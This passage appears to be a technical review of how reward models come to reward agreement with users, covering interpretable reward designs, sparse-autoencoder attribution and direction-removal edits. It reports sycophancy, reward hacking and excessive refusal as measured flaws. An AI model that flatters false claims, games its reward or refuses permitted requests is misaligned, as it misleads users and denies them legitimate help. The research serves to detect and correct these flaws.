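The strongest feature in Chatbot Arena is refusing the user's request, which lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points. In pairs with high values of this feature, one answer properly refuses a toxic request and the other often complies, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score, accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on the other questions stayed within the margin of error.

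Applying the same treatment to agreement would have the same drawback as a negative w, unless a developer first picked out the pairs in which the user's claim is false. WIMHF cannot identify those pairs from the answers alone.

Developers can also use features to limit what a system learns from an individual. Movva and colleagues fitted personal weights for a single feature, prose versus lists, and kept all other weights the same for everyone. With sixteen conversations per annotator, this raised the AUC by about 1%. A developer could use this method to fit the reward to each user's layout preferences without also fitting it to their taste for being agreed with.

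### Reward models with named parts

An ordinary reward model computes its score from its last activation φ(x, y) as r = w · φ(x, y), where w is the reward head. The individual entries of φ have no obvious meaning. Several designs replace them with quantities that people can name, and most of these designs have the form

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) cₖ(x, y).

Here cₖ is the amount of concept k in the answer, and wₖ is that concept's weight, which may depend on the prompt.

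#### Concepts chosen in advance

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model built from datasets that rate each answer on separate scales. A linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then takes the prompt and gives the ratings non-negative weights that sum to 1, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a maths problem. The network learns to set these weights from ordinary comparisons between answers.

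Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM replaces each rating cₖ with

c′ₖ = cₖ − λₖ c_verbosity.

It chooses λₖ so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. Applying the same correction to agreement could penalize agreement even when the original reward did not depend on it. In the earlier four-answer example, where only helpfulness earned a reward, the covariance of reward and agreement was 0.15 and the variance of agreement was 0.25, so with ordinary linear correlation λ is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. The correction removes the correlation, but a helpful answer now gets 0.4 if it agrees and 1 if it does not.

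*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum with ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and readability. The design is a concept bottleneck because information about the answer can reach the score only through these concepts. Training requires a preference for each pair of answers and, for some pairs, GPT-4o's judgement of which answer is more truthful, more readable and so on. To need fewer of these judgements, the method estimates the model's uncertainty about each concept and selects the label expected to reduce that uncertainty the most. The concept scores improved faster than with randomly chosen labels, while accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same.

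Agreement is not among the ten concepts. If people's choices favour it, this reward model can reward it only through another concept, such as helpfulness, and the weights would not show this.

#### Concepts found first and named later

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, need only ordinary comparisons. For each pair, they subtract the activation for the rejected answer from the activation for the preferred one, which gives a vector z. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to one another, along which these vectors vary most. Each direction serves as a separate reward head, and the reward for a particular user is

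R(x, y) = Σᵢ kᵢ (vᵢ · φ(x, y)).

The weights kᵢ come from a small sample of the user's choices, and heads that predict those choices better get more weight. Luo and colleagues call the result a decomposed reward model.

People's preferences have little influence on the directions. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns z into −z, but PCA works from the products zzᵀ, which stay the same. PCA therefore finds how the answers differ, and apart from a step that centres the data, preferences matter only when someone chooses the sign and weight of each head. In Movva and colleagues' terms, the directions describe measurable preferences.

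SARM, the design of Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, puts an SAE inside the reward model. The researchers trained the SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in order to capture the meaning of whole passages. They then discarded the layers above it and attached a new reward head to the features:

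R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, with z = TopK(W(a − b)).

The vector a is the activation at the last token of the answer, W and b are the SAE's learned weights and offset, and TopK sets all but the K largest features to zero. In the version built on Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, the SAE has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active. Training on 80,000 ordinary comparisons adjusts the reward head and the layers below the SAE but leaves the SAE fixed. GPT-4o names the features afterwards, based on texts that activate them.

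Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model untouched. They find the 128 SAE features that are active more often in preferred answers and the 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. They then compute the dot product of the activation a with each feature's direction dⱼ and feed the 256 results to a small neural network:

R(x, y) = f(d₁ · a, …, d₂₅₆ · a).

The network f has about 130,000 trainable parameters and was trained on about 1,000 comparisons per task. The reward models it was compared with have at least 39 million trainable parameters.

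### Accuracy and control

RewardBench, which several of these papers use, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. RewardBench 2 is its successor.

| Design | Labels needed | Accuracy against an ordinary reward model | Can a user change one feature's weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Ratings on 19 scales, plus comparisons | 89.0 against 83.6 on RewardBench | In principle, but the weights change with the prompt |
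| Decomposed reward model | Comparisons, plus a few from each user | Best single head: 86.9 against 86.2 on RewardBench (8 billion parameters) | Yes, though the method fits the weights to a user's choices |
| Concept bottleneck | Comparisons, plus judgements on ten concepts | Compared only with variants of itself | In principle, but the weights change with the prompt |
| SARM | Comparisons | 73.6 against 71.8 on RewardBench 2 | Yes, tested on one safety feature |
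| SparseRM | About 1,000 comparisons per task | Highest of five reward models on truthfulness, above most on safety | No, because a neural network mixes the features |

Making a reward model's parts readable evidently need not reduce its accuracy, but the comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of the design. ArmoRM learned from detailed ratings as well as preference comparisons, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9% while it gained on harder chat and reasoning. SARM's leading score comes from its largest version, and the two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2.

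In the only direct test of changing a weight, Zhang and colleagues took the SARM feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while all other scores, including those for the rejected answers to the same prompts, hardly changed. A developer would want this kind of control over agreement, provided the feature responded only to unwanted agreement.

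### Whether the names fit

A feature's weight is useful only if the feature represents what its name suggests. SARM's "ethical considerations" feature has a positive weight, but it also activates on the closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who raised this weight to reward ethical care might also reward polite endings. SARM's design makes such mixtures hard to rule out because the layers below the SAE keep changing during reward training and can learn to activate an existing feature for anything that labellers like.

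Directions at right angles need not correspond to separate concepts either. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 heads on several preference categories. In the smaller of their two reward models, one head was best at both humour and user-friendliness, and another was best at both storytelling and creative language. Some categories have just over 80 examples, and the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score around 64% on a set that small. The winning scores of 80% to 96% are well above that, but they are probably somewhat inflated. Movva and colleagues also tried PCA in place of their SAE, and only about 5 of 32 directions received a description that passed the check, compared with about 20 for the SAE. They used text embeddings rather than a reward model's activations, so PCA might do better in Luo and colleagues' setting.

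High accuracy is weak evidence that the names are correct. When Liu and colleagues replaced SparseRM's selected directions with random ones, accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.0% on one safety dataset and from 93.6% to 90.7% on truthfulness. Almost any set of directions evidently captures much of the information about preferences. The dot products also make the names less reliable, because an activation can have a large component along a feature's direction while the feature is inactive. Feeding the network the actual feature values avoids this problem but reduced accuracy by about two points.

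The extended version, *SparseRM* (2025), also gives a rare example of a feature related to agreement. Among the features selected for truthfulness, it lists one for "Negation or disagreement" and another for "WRONG, untrue remarks", and interprets them as signs that the model judges whether statements are correct. The data come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A truthful answer to such a question often has to deny something, so a reward model could do well by rewarding disagreement instead of truth. It would then give lower scores to answers that correctly confirm what a user believes.

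Laguna and colleagues report that when the language model supplying the activations had probably seen the preference dataset during training, its activations for the different concepts were strongly correlated, and extra concept labels no longer helped. They also object that ArmoRM's developers did not test how accurately it measures each concept.

### The sum is one number again

However carefully a reward model separates its concepts, reinforcement learning uses only the total, and the advantage multiplies the whole gradient as before.

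The parts do help with the covariance rule. On a given prompt the weights are constant, so for any attribute g

Cov(g, R) = Σₖ wₖ Cov(g, cₖ).

In the four-answer example, suppose the reward is 1 for being helpful plus w for agreeing. Agreement then initially rises at a rate of 0.15 + 0.25w, which is 0.30 when w is 0.6. Setting w to zero only halves this rate, because helpful answers still agree more often. The rate is zero when w is −0.6, the same penalty that the correlation-removing correction produced.

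This breakdown is useful even if the names are wrong. A developer can sample answers from the policy on prompts that contain a false claim, have people mark the answers that endorse the claim, and calculate each term of the sum. If the part called "helpfulness" contributes most, it is rewarding unwanted agreement despite its name. The calculation works for ArmoRM, concept bottlenecks, decomposed reward models and SARM, but not for SparseRM, whose score is not a weighted sum.

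None of these papers reports training a policy on a reward after changing a concept's weight. Movva and colleagues changed labels and scored the resulting reward model on a benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues changed a weight and looked at the scores. The main experiments on ArmoRM, decomposed reward models and concept bottlenecks also test only the reward model.

Liu and colleagues trained policies using an unedited SparseRM, but only to filter the training data. In each of five rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each question, one meant to be better than the other, and they discarded the pairs that SparseRM ranked in the opposite order. They then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without using a scalar reward. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on TruthfulQA's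 multiple-choice questions was 65.2% with the SparseRM filter, 62.5% with an ordinary reward model as the filter and 62.0% with no filter. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether training changed how often the policy agreed with users.

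## Finding which features an existing reward model pays for

Most reward models in use have no labeled components, so a developer who wants to know whether one rewards agreement has to examine its internals after training. Zhang and colleagues built an SAE into their reward model and trained a new head on its features. For an existing reward model, a developer can train an SAE on the activations that enter the model's current head and use it to estimate how much each feature adds to the score.

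### Splitting the reward over features

The reward head w turns the activation h at the final token into the score r = w · h + b, where b is a constant. The SAE rewrites h as

h = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + c + e.

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is its direction, c is a fixed offset and e is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

r = Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · e + (w · c + b).

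Each feature contributes its activation times its reward alignment, w · dᵢ, to the reward. The alignment is the number of reward points per unit of activation. It is the same for every prompt and answer, and a developer can compute it from the weights alone. The last bracket is constant, so it cancels when a developer compares two answers.

Suppose again that a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5. A hypothetical reward model might score a reply that agrees and a reply that corrects the mistake as follows.

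| Feature | Reward alignment | Activation in endorsement | Activation in correction | Effect on the endorsement's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the user's figure | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Correct subtraction | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | −2.0 |
| Friendly closing line | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The endorsement scores 0.8 points lower than the correct answer, so an accuracy benchmark would not reveal a problem. But the reward model still adds 1.2 points for endorsing the user's figure. On a harder sum, where the subtraction feature might reach only 2, the false answer would score 0.2 points higher than the correct one.

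A list of features ranked by alignment can mislead, because a feature that is equally active in every answer to a prompt cannot affect which answer scores highest. The covariance breakdown from the previous section applies here, with alignments as the weights and activations as the parts, plus a term for the SAE's error.

That error can matter even when it is small. Ordinary SAE training treats errors in all directions alike, although only errors along w change the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, therefore add a second term to the training loss:

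‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (w · h − w · ĥ)²,

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction. A developer should in any case check how much of the reward difference between answers the features account for.

The formula is also exact only for the activation that enters the head. Many models normalise the residual stream just before the head. In Llama models, this step divides the vector by its size and rescales each entry, so the alignments for an SAE trained before it must be adjusted differently for each answer. Training the SAE after the normalisation avoids this problem. For an SAE in an earlier layer, w · dᵢ is a poor guide to the feature's effect on the reward, because later layers transform the feature before it reaches the head. The gradient of the reward with respect to that layer's activation can replace w, as in Goodfire's formula, but the result is an approximation.

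### Picking out the suspicious features

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so a developer needs a way to shortlist them. Beigi and colleagues shortlist features using known examples of reward hacking, which are answers that score well for bad reasons. The reward they analyse is reconstructed from a language model's behaviour before and after preference training. To reconstruct it, they train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which all the other answers come from the original model. If training reached the tilted policy π_t described earlier, a network that does this perfectly has recovered the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the original ones at 0.89 or higher.

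They then split the reconstructed reward into SAE features and compute each feature's mean contribution on the hacked examples, H̄ᵢ. They flag the feature if H̄ᵢ is positive and

(H̄ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ > 2,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary answers. They report that the flagged features identify hacked answers with more than 90% precision. The tests covered excessive length, excessive refusal and an artificial reward, but not sycophancy.

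This rule can miss a feature for agreement. Suppose a feature adds one point whenever it is active, and it is active in a share p of ordinary answers. Then μ is p and σ is √(p(1 − p)). Even if the feature is active in every hacked example, it passes the threshold only when 1 − p is greater than 2√(p(1 − p)), so p must be below 0.2. Agreement is common in ordinary conversation, so a feature for it could easily be active too often for the rule to flag. A better baseline would be answers that correct the user in response to the same prompts.

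An earlier paper by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), looked for the effects of the reward inside the policy. They trained SAEs on the layers that changed most during preference training, then trained probes on the SAEs' outputs to estimate the feedback a text would have received. In one task, the true reward was a sum of word-sentiment scores, so they could check the estimates against it. This method examines what a policy learned, which can differ from what its reward model rewards.

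### Testing the reading by intervention

A feature's contribution shows how the reward model's head uses that feature. Experiments are still needed to test whether the feature represents agreement and whether agreeing raises the score.

Removing a feature from the last layer, by replacing h with h − fᵢdᵢ, provides no new information, because the reward always changes by −fᵢ(w · dᵢ), the negative of the contribution already calculated. Removing it from an earlier layer is a useful test, because the remaining layers have to process the altered activation. Changing the text is another useful test, and it requires no assumptions about the network's internals.

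An informal investigation in 2024 applied SAEs to six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. The investigation used gradients to shortlist 300 features, then removed each in turn to measure its actual effect. Some of the features responded to phrases such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected". Answers to simple factual questions scored much higher when they included such a concession. Removing three of the features lowered the reward but eliminated only part of the gain, so something else in the model also rewarded the concession.

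That investigation sampled only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest reward gaps. It also found SAEs on later layers harder to interpret, which is a drawback for the method described here because the contributions are exact only at the last layer.

To distinguish kinds of agreement, a developer can vary the user's claim and the reply separately. With the sum 18 − 12, this gives four cases:

| | Reply: 5 | Reply: 6 |
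|---|---|---|
| **User suggests 5** | Unwanted agreement | Correction |
| **User suggests 6** | Wrong contradiction | Warranted agreement |

A feature for agreement in general should be active in the top-left and bottom-right cases, a feature for correctness in the right-hand column, and a feature for unwanted agreement only in the top-left case. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) illustrates the risk of pooling the cases. In the language models it examines, a linear classifier can separate sycophantic from factual agreement, but a steering direction computed from both together does not appear to affect one more than the other.

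### Concept directions in two reward models

The most direct published attempt to measure the reward for agreement inside finished reward models is *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint from April that introduces a software library of the same name. The paper includes the SAE formula, but its experiments use concept directions instead. They cover Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has an ordinary reward head, and ArmoRM, with its 19 ratings.

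For each of six concepts, Nadaf computed a direction from pairs of answers with and without the concept. The alignment is the cosine between this direction and the reward head. Nadaf then added multiples of the direction, from −2 to 2, to the residual stream and measured how many points the reward changed per unit, which the paper calls the causal slope. The ratio in the table is the Skywork slope divided by the Skywork alignment.

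| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | +0.0063 |
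| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | +0.0063 |

These numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem that Skywork rewards agreement more than helpfulness, even though an alignment of 0.340 is far from chance. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016.

#### The slope repeats the alignment

The ratio is nearly constant because of where the direction goes in. By default, the library adds it at the final layer. If v is a direction of length 1, then apart from the normalisation

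r(h + αv) − r(h) = α (w · v) = α ‖w‖ cos(w, v).

For any direction, the slope is therefore the alignment times the length of the reward head. A linear head gives a straight line even for a random vector, so the straight response doesn't show that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, though Nadaf takes it as a strong sign of this. The small variation in the ratio probably comes from the normalisation. Independent evidence would require adding the direction at a middle layer or changing the text.

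#### The alignment repeats the scores

The alignment adds little to the scores of the example answers. Let δ be the mean activation of the examples with a concept minus the mean activation of those without it. If we again leave out the normalisation, w · δ equals the difference between the two groups' mean rewards. A positive alignment for agreement therefore means that Nadaf's examples of agreement scored higher, on average, than the answers paired with them. If those examples mostly agreed with true claims, a good reward model should score them higher.

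The alignments for confidence and hedging show how much the choice of examples matters. Both are positive and almost equal, although the two concepts are near opposites and their directions should have alignments of opposite sign. The two sets of examples probably share some other quality that Skywork rewards, such as being more complete or better written. As a rough estimate, suppose the confidence direction is s + c and the hedging direction is s − c, where s is the shared part and c is the part specific to confidence. Then s contributes the average of the two alignments, 0.253, and c contributes only 0.008. If the agreement direction contained the same shared part, that part would account for about three-quarters of agreement's alignment of 0.340.

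Nadaf also measured directions for four broad dimensions of quality in Skywork (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). Their cosines with one another were between 0.53 and 0.92, which also suggests a shared component. Near the output of a model trained to produce a single score, the two sides of many contrasts may differ mainly in how highly the model rates the answers.

#### Why ArmoRM's values are smaller

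ArmoRM's slopes are around a hundredth of Skywork's, but its rewards are also smaller by about that factor. On the helpfulness comparisons, the average reward gap between the better and worse answer was 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. As a percentage of this gap, the slope per unit of the helpfulness direction is about 13% in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM, and the slope for agreement is 16% and 4%. The two models still differ after this adjustment, but by far less than their raw slopes do.

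A difference of scale can't explain ArmoRM's low alignments, because a cosine doesn't depend on vector length. Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't line up with any single concept. However, the alignment calculation uses the plain average of the 19 rating directions, whereas ArmoRM weights them differently for each prompt. The slopes come from the model's actual output, and for ArmoRM the ratio of slope to alignment varies by a factor of two. We would expect this variation if the average is a poor substitute for the direction that determines the score.

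#### Agreement rewarded, sycophancy penalised

Nadaf also compared honest corrections with flattering endorsements of false claims. Both models scored the flattering answers lower (Cohen's d = −5.82 for Skywork and −11.92 for ArmoRM). Nadaf infers that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery.

This may be true, and it fits the distinction between warranted and unwanted agreement. But the test used only two pairs of answers, and Nadaf recommends at least 30 for a reliable result. Cohen's d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation, so reward differences of −1 and −2 would give the same value as differences of −0.01 and −0.02. A large value from two pairs means only that the two differences were similar. The test also combines praise with false agreement, so it can't show which lowered the score. *One Bias After Another*, a broader study by Fein, Lamparth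 and colleagues, is less reassuring. It found that sycophancy is among the biases that persist in five high-quality reward models.

### When attribution and patching disagree

The reward can also be divided among the network components that produced it. Each of the 32 layers in Skywork and ArmoRM has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so h is the sum of these 64 outputs and the initial embedding. A component's attribution is the dot product of w with its output.

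Activation patching instead measures how far the reward falls when a component's output on the preferred answer is replaced with its output on the rejected one and the later layers are rerun. Nadaf compared the two methods on one pair of answers for each of three dimensions. The rank correlation across the 64 components averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, with individual values from −0.445 to +0.125.

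Some disagreement between attribution and patching is inevitable. Suppose an early layer detects that the user's claim is false and represents this at right angles to w. A late layer uses that output to add 5 points along w. Attribution gives the late layer all 5 points and the early layer none, although the points would disappear without the early layer's output. Skywork's helpfulness pair fits this pattern. The last MLP had the highest attribution, 5.60, while the first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31.

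Nadaf's other explanation is redundancy, meaning that patching a late MLP has almost no effect because parallel paths compensate for it. This can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the reward head come after it. Swapping its output at the final token should change the reward by roughly the difference between its two attributions.

A simpler explanation is that when answers differ in length, the library swaps activations only at the positions that both texts have. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activation, so patching the last MLP cannot change the reward. If the preferred answer is shorter, its final token receives an activation from the middle of the other answer. The early results also look suspect. An effect of 30.31 is more than four times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness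 pairs, which suggests that the swap garbled the text's representation rather than just removing whatever made the answer better.

The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence about reward models in general. It is still good practice to explore with attribution and check important claims by patching, as the *reward-lens* documentation advises. For SAE features at the last layer, the contributions are still arithmetically correct, but they don't show which earlier computation activated a feature.

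### Testing features through the training data

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, tested their features by changing the data and training new reward models. They started with reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 comparisons concerning safety. They put an SAE with 16,384 features three-quarters of the way through each model. Because later layers separate these features from the head, they did not use reward alignment to choose among them. They used the score

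sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C),

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the feature's total activations on preferred and rejected answers. The constant C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how closely the highest-ranked features related to safety, and Li and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating.

They ranked the comparisons by how strongly these features favoured the preferred answer, reversed the labels of the highest-ranked ones and trained new reward models. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench with 5% of the labels reversed.

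| How they chose the reversed labels | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Accuracy fell by about 20 points on safety and not at all on chat, so the features evidently identified the comparisons that taught the model about safety. Choosing comparisons by reward gap lowered accuracy in every category. Using the features to improve the model had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of comparisons that the features supported least raised safety accuracy by less than two points, to 94.2% in the smaller model and 96.5% in the larger one.

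A developer could use the same procedure to find the comparisons that teach a model to reward agreement. But the developer would first have to pick out the pairs in which the user's claim is false, as with WIMHF's relabelling. Li and colleagues changed only the data and left altering the features directly to later work, so they did not establish how much their original reward models relied on each feature.

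### When two goals use the same neurons

Even a correctly identified feature may be hard to change without side effects. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied this for a different pair of goals. They trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on hh-rlhf, some only on its helpfulness comparisons, some only on its harmlessness comparisons, and some on both. In each model, they selected the 10% of neurons (single units within a layer) with the highest average activation on the relevant data.

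Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points. In the helpfulness models, the same procedure lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons serve one goal and often suppress the other.

The gains could also be explained by the harmlessness models becoming worse at telling answers apart. Before the change, they preferred a refusal on 98.7% of the XSTest prompts that called for one, but an answer on only 5.8% of the prompts that called for an answer. Afterwards the figures were 71.2% and 32.8%, both closer to the 50% that guessing would give.

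The evidence for shared neurons is more useful. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, so a 50% overlap between sets of equal size means that two-thirds of the neurons in each set are shared. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the models trained on both goals lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons specific to one goal never lowered accuracy by more than about 1.2 points. There are roughly twice as many shared neurons as neurons specific to either goal, but that alone would hardly explain such a large difference.

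Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-goal models into the combined ones. They scored each task +1 if the copies from both models moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence of conflict comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks.

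This study did not measure agreement, and its models were much smaller than current reward models. If helpfulness and agreement also share neurons, switching those neurons off would damage both. Removing a direction from the reward could still work, because concepts can share neurons without sharing a direction. For example, with two neurons, helpfulness might lie along (1, 1) and agreement along (1, −1). Both use both neurons, but the directions are at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact.

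## Subtracting agreement from the reward model

Once a developer has a direction that represents agreement, the simplest remedy is to remove it from the activation that enters the reward head. The reward then no longer depends on that direction, and the reward model needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues tested this method, called null-space projection, on several biases in five trained reward models. It worked well for length and expressions of uncertainty, less consistently for an answer's position in a list, and poorly for agreement with the user.

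### What the projection does to the reward

The method starts from contrast pairs, which are answers that differ in one feature and as little else as possible. For agreement, the user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is X". One reply says that the answer is X, and the other gives a different answer. Fein and colleagues run both replies through the reward model and record the activation h at the last token, just before the reward head. The direction p is the mean activation of the agreeing replies minus the mean of the disagreeing ones, scaled to length 1. They then replace h with

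h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

Here p · h is the size of the activation's component along p, and α is the strength of the projection. An α of 1 removes the component, 0.5 removes half of it, and anything above 1 reverses its sign.

Since the reward head computes r = w · h + b, the new reward is

r′ = w · h′ + b = r − α (w · p)(p · h).

Regrouping the terms gives r′ = (w − α (w · p) p) · h + b. A developer can therefore get the same scores by editing the reward head once instead of changing the activations. The subtraction is also equivalent to a penalty of α (w · p) points for each unit of p · h, at the same rate for every prompt. If w · p is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus, so the same procedure can also correct a reward model that scores answers lower for having a feature. Subtracting at an earlier layer is not equivalent to either the head edit or the fixed-rate penalty.

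With α = 1, the two groups of replies that define p have exactly the same mean reward, because p points from one group's mean to the other's and movement along p no longer changes the edited head's output. The choice of pairs therefore determines which kinds of replies get equal rewards on average. If half of the users' suggestions are true and half are false, those are agreeing and disagreeing replies, which is close to the target set out at the beginning. If all the suggestions are false, endorsing a false claim gets the same average reward as correcting it, which would make a reward model worse if it already gave corrections higher rewards.

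To remove several directions at once, Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. This procedure subtracts from the second direction its component along the first, rescales the result to length 1, and does the same for each later direction, subtracting its components along all the earlier ones. Without this step, the projection would subtract any shared part more than once. With two identical directions and α = 1, for example, it would turn a reward for the feature into an equally large penalty.

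### When agreement overlaps with helpfulness

A small example shows what the projection can do to helpfulness. Let the reward head w, the agreement direction a and the helpfulness direction q all have length 1. We can use the alignments that Nadaf measured in a Skywork reward model, 0.340 for agreement and 0.290 for helpfulness, and assume that the cosine between a and q is 0.5. Removing a changes the head to w − 0.340a, so the reward per unit of helpfulness becomes

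0.290 − 0.340 × 0.5 = 0.120.

An edit aimed at agreement has removed 59% of the reward for helpfulness.

A developer could preserve the reward for helpfulness by removing only the part of a that is perpendicular to q. That part is a − 0.5q, which has length √0.75 ≈ 0.866. Scaling it to length 1 gives u, whose alignment with the head is (0.340 − 0.145) / 0.866 ≈ 0.225. Removing u leaves the reward for helpfulness at 0.290 but lowers the reward for agreement only to 0.340 − 0.225 × 0.866 = 0.145. The remaining 0.145 comes entirely from the part that agreement shares with helpfulness. Raising α to 1.74 along u would reduce the reward for agreement to zero.

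| Edit | Reward per unit of agreement (a) | Reward per unit of helpfulness (q) | Reward per unit of agreement's own part (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.340 | 0.290 | 0.225 |
| Remove a | 0 | 0.120 | −0.069 |
| Remove u | 0.145 | 0.290 | 0 |
| Remove u with α = 1.74 | 0 | 0.290 | −0.167 |

The last column gives the change in reward when an answer becomes more agreeable but its component along q stays the same. Two of the edits make this change negative, so if the reward model represents two answers as equally helpful, the more agreeable one gets a lower reward.

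The best edit depends on what the shared part represents. If it represents confirming a user's correct claims, which can be useful, the remaining 0.145 may be a legitimate reward for helpfulness. But if the helpful examples used to find q happened to agree with the user more than the unhelpful ones did, the 0.145 still rewards agreement. The geometry is the same in both cases, so the developer has to look at the examples to tell them apart.

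The damage also grows with the overlap. At a cosine of about 0.85, removing the direction a would eliminate the reward for helpfulness, and at higher cosines helpfulness would be penalized. Such a large overlap is conceivable because some of Nadaf's broad quality directions aligned closely in the same model. Nadaf proposes subtracting agreement from this reward head and training a policy on the edited reward, but did not run the experiment.

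### Where the projection worked

Fein and colleagues tested three models from Skywork's later V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older, weaker one built on DeBERTa. To study length, they took grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset and compared an incorrect answer with a short and a long version of a correct one. The short version averaged 171 words and the long one 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer both versions to the incorrect answer equally often.

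| Reward model | Accuracy with short correct answer, before → after (%) | Accuracy with long correct answer, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI, 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa favoured long answers, while the four newer models penalised them. The projection narrowed the gap in both directions, as the sign of w · p implies, but had little effect on Skywork-Llama. DeBERTa's apparent accuracy of 83.7% came from its preference for length, since the model did no better than guessing once that preference was removed.

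For uncertainty, the paired answers differed only in whether they opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this phrase to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the projection, adding it changed accuracy by less than 4 points in either direction. The reward models also still distinguished appropriate from inappropriate hedging. Overall, they scored the direct version of the correct answer higher on questions they ranked correctly, and the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong. Removing a feature's direction therefore need not remove a network's ability to distinguish when the feature is appropriate, and a developer would hope for the same result with agreement.

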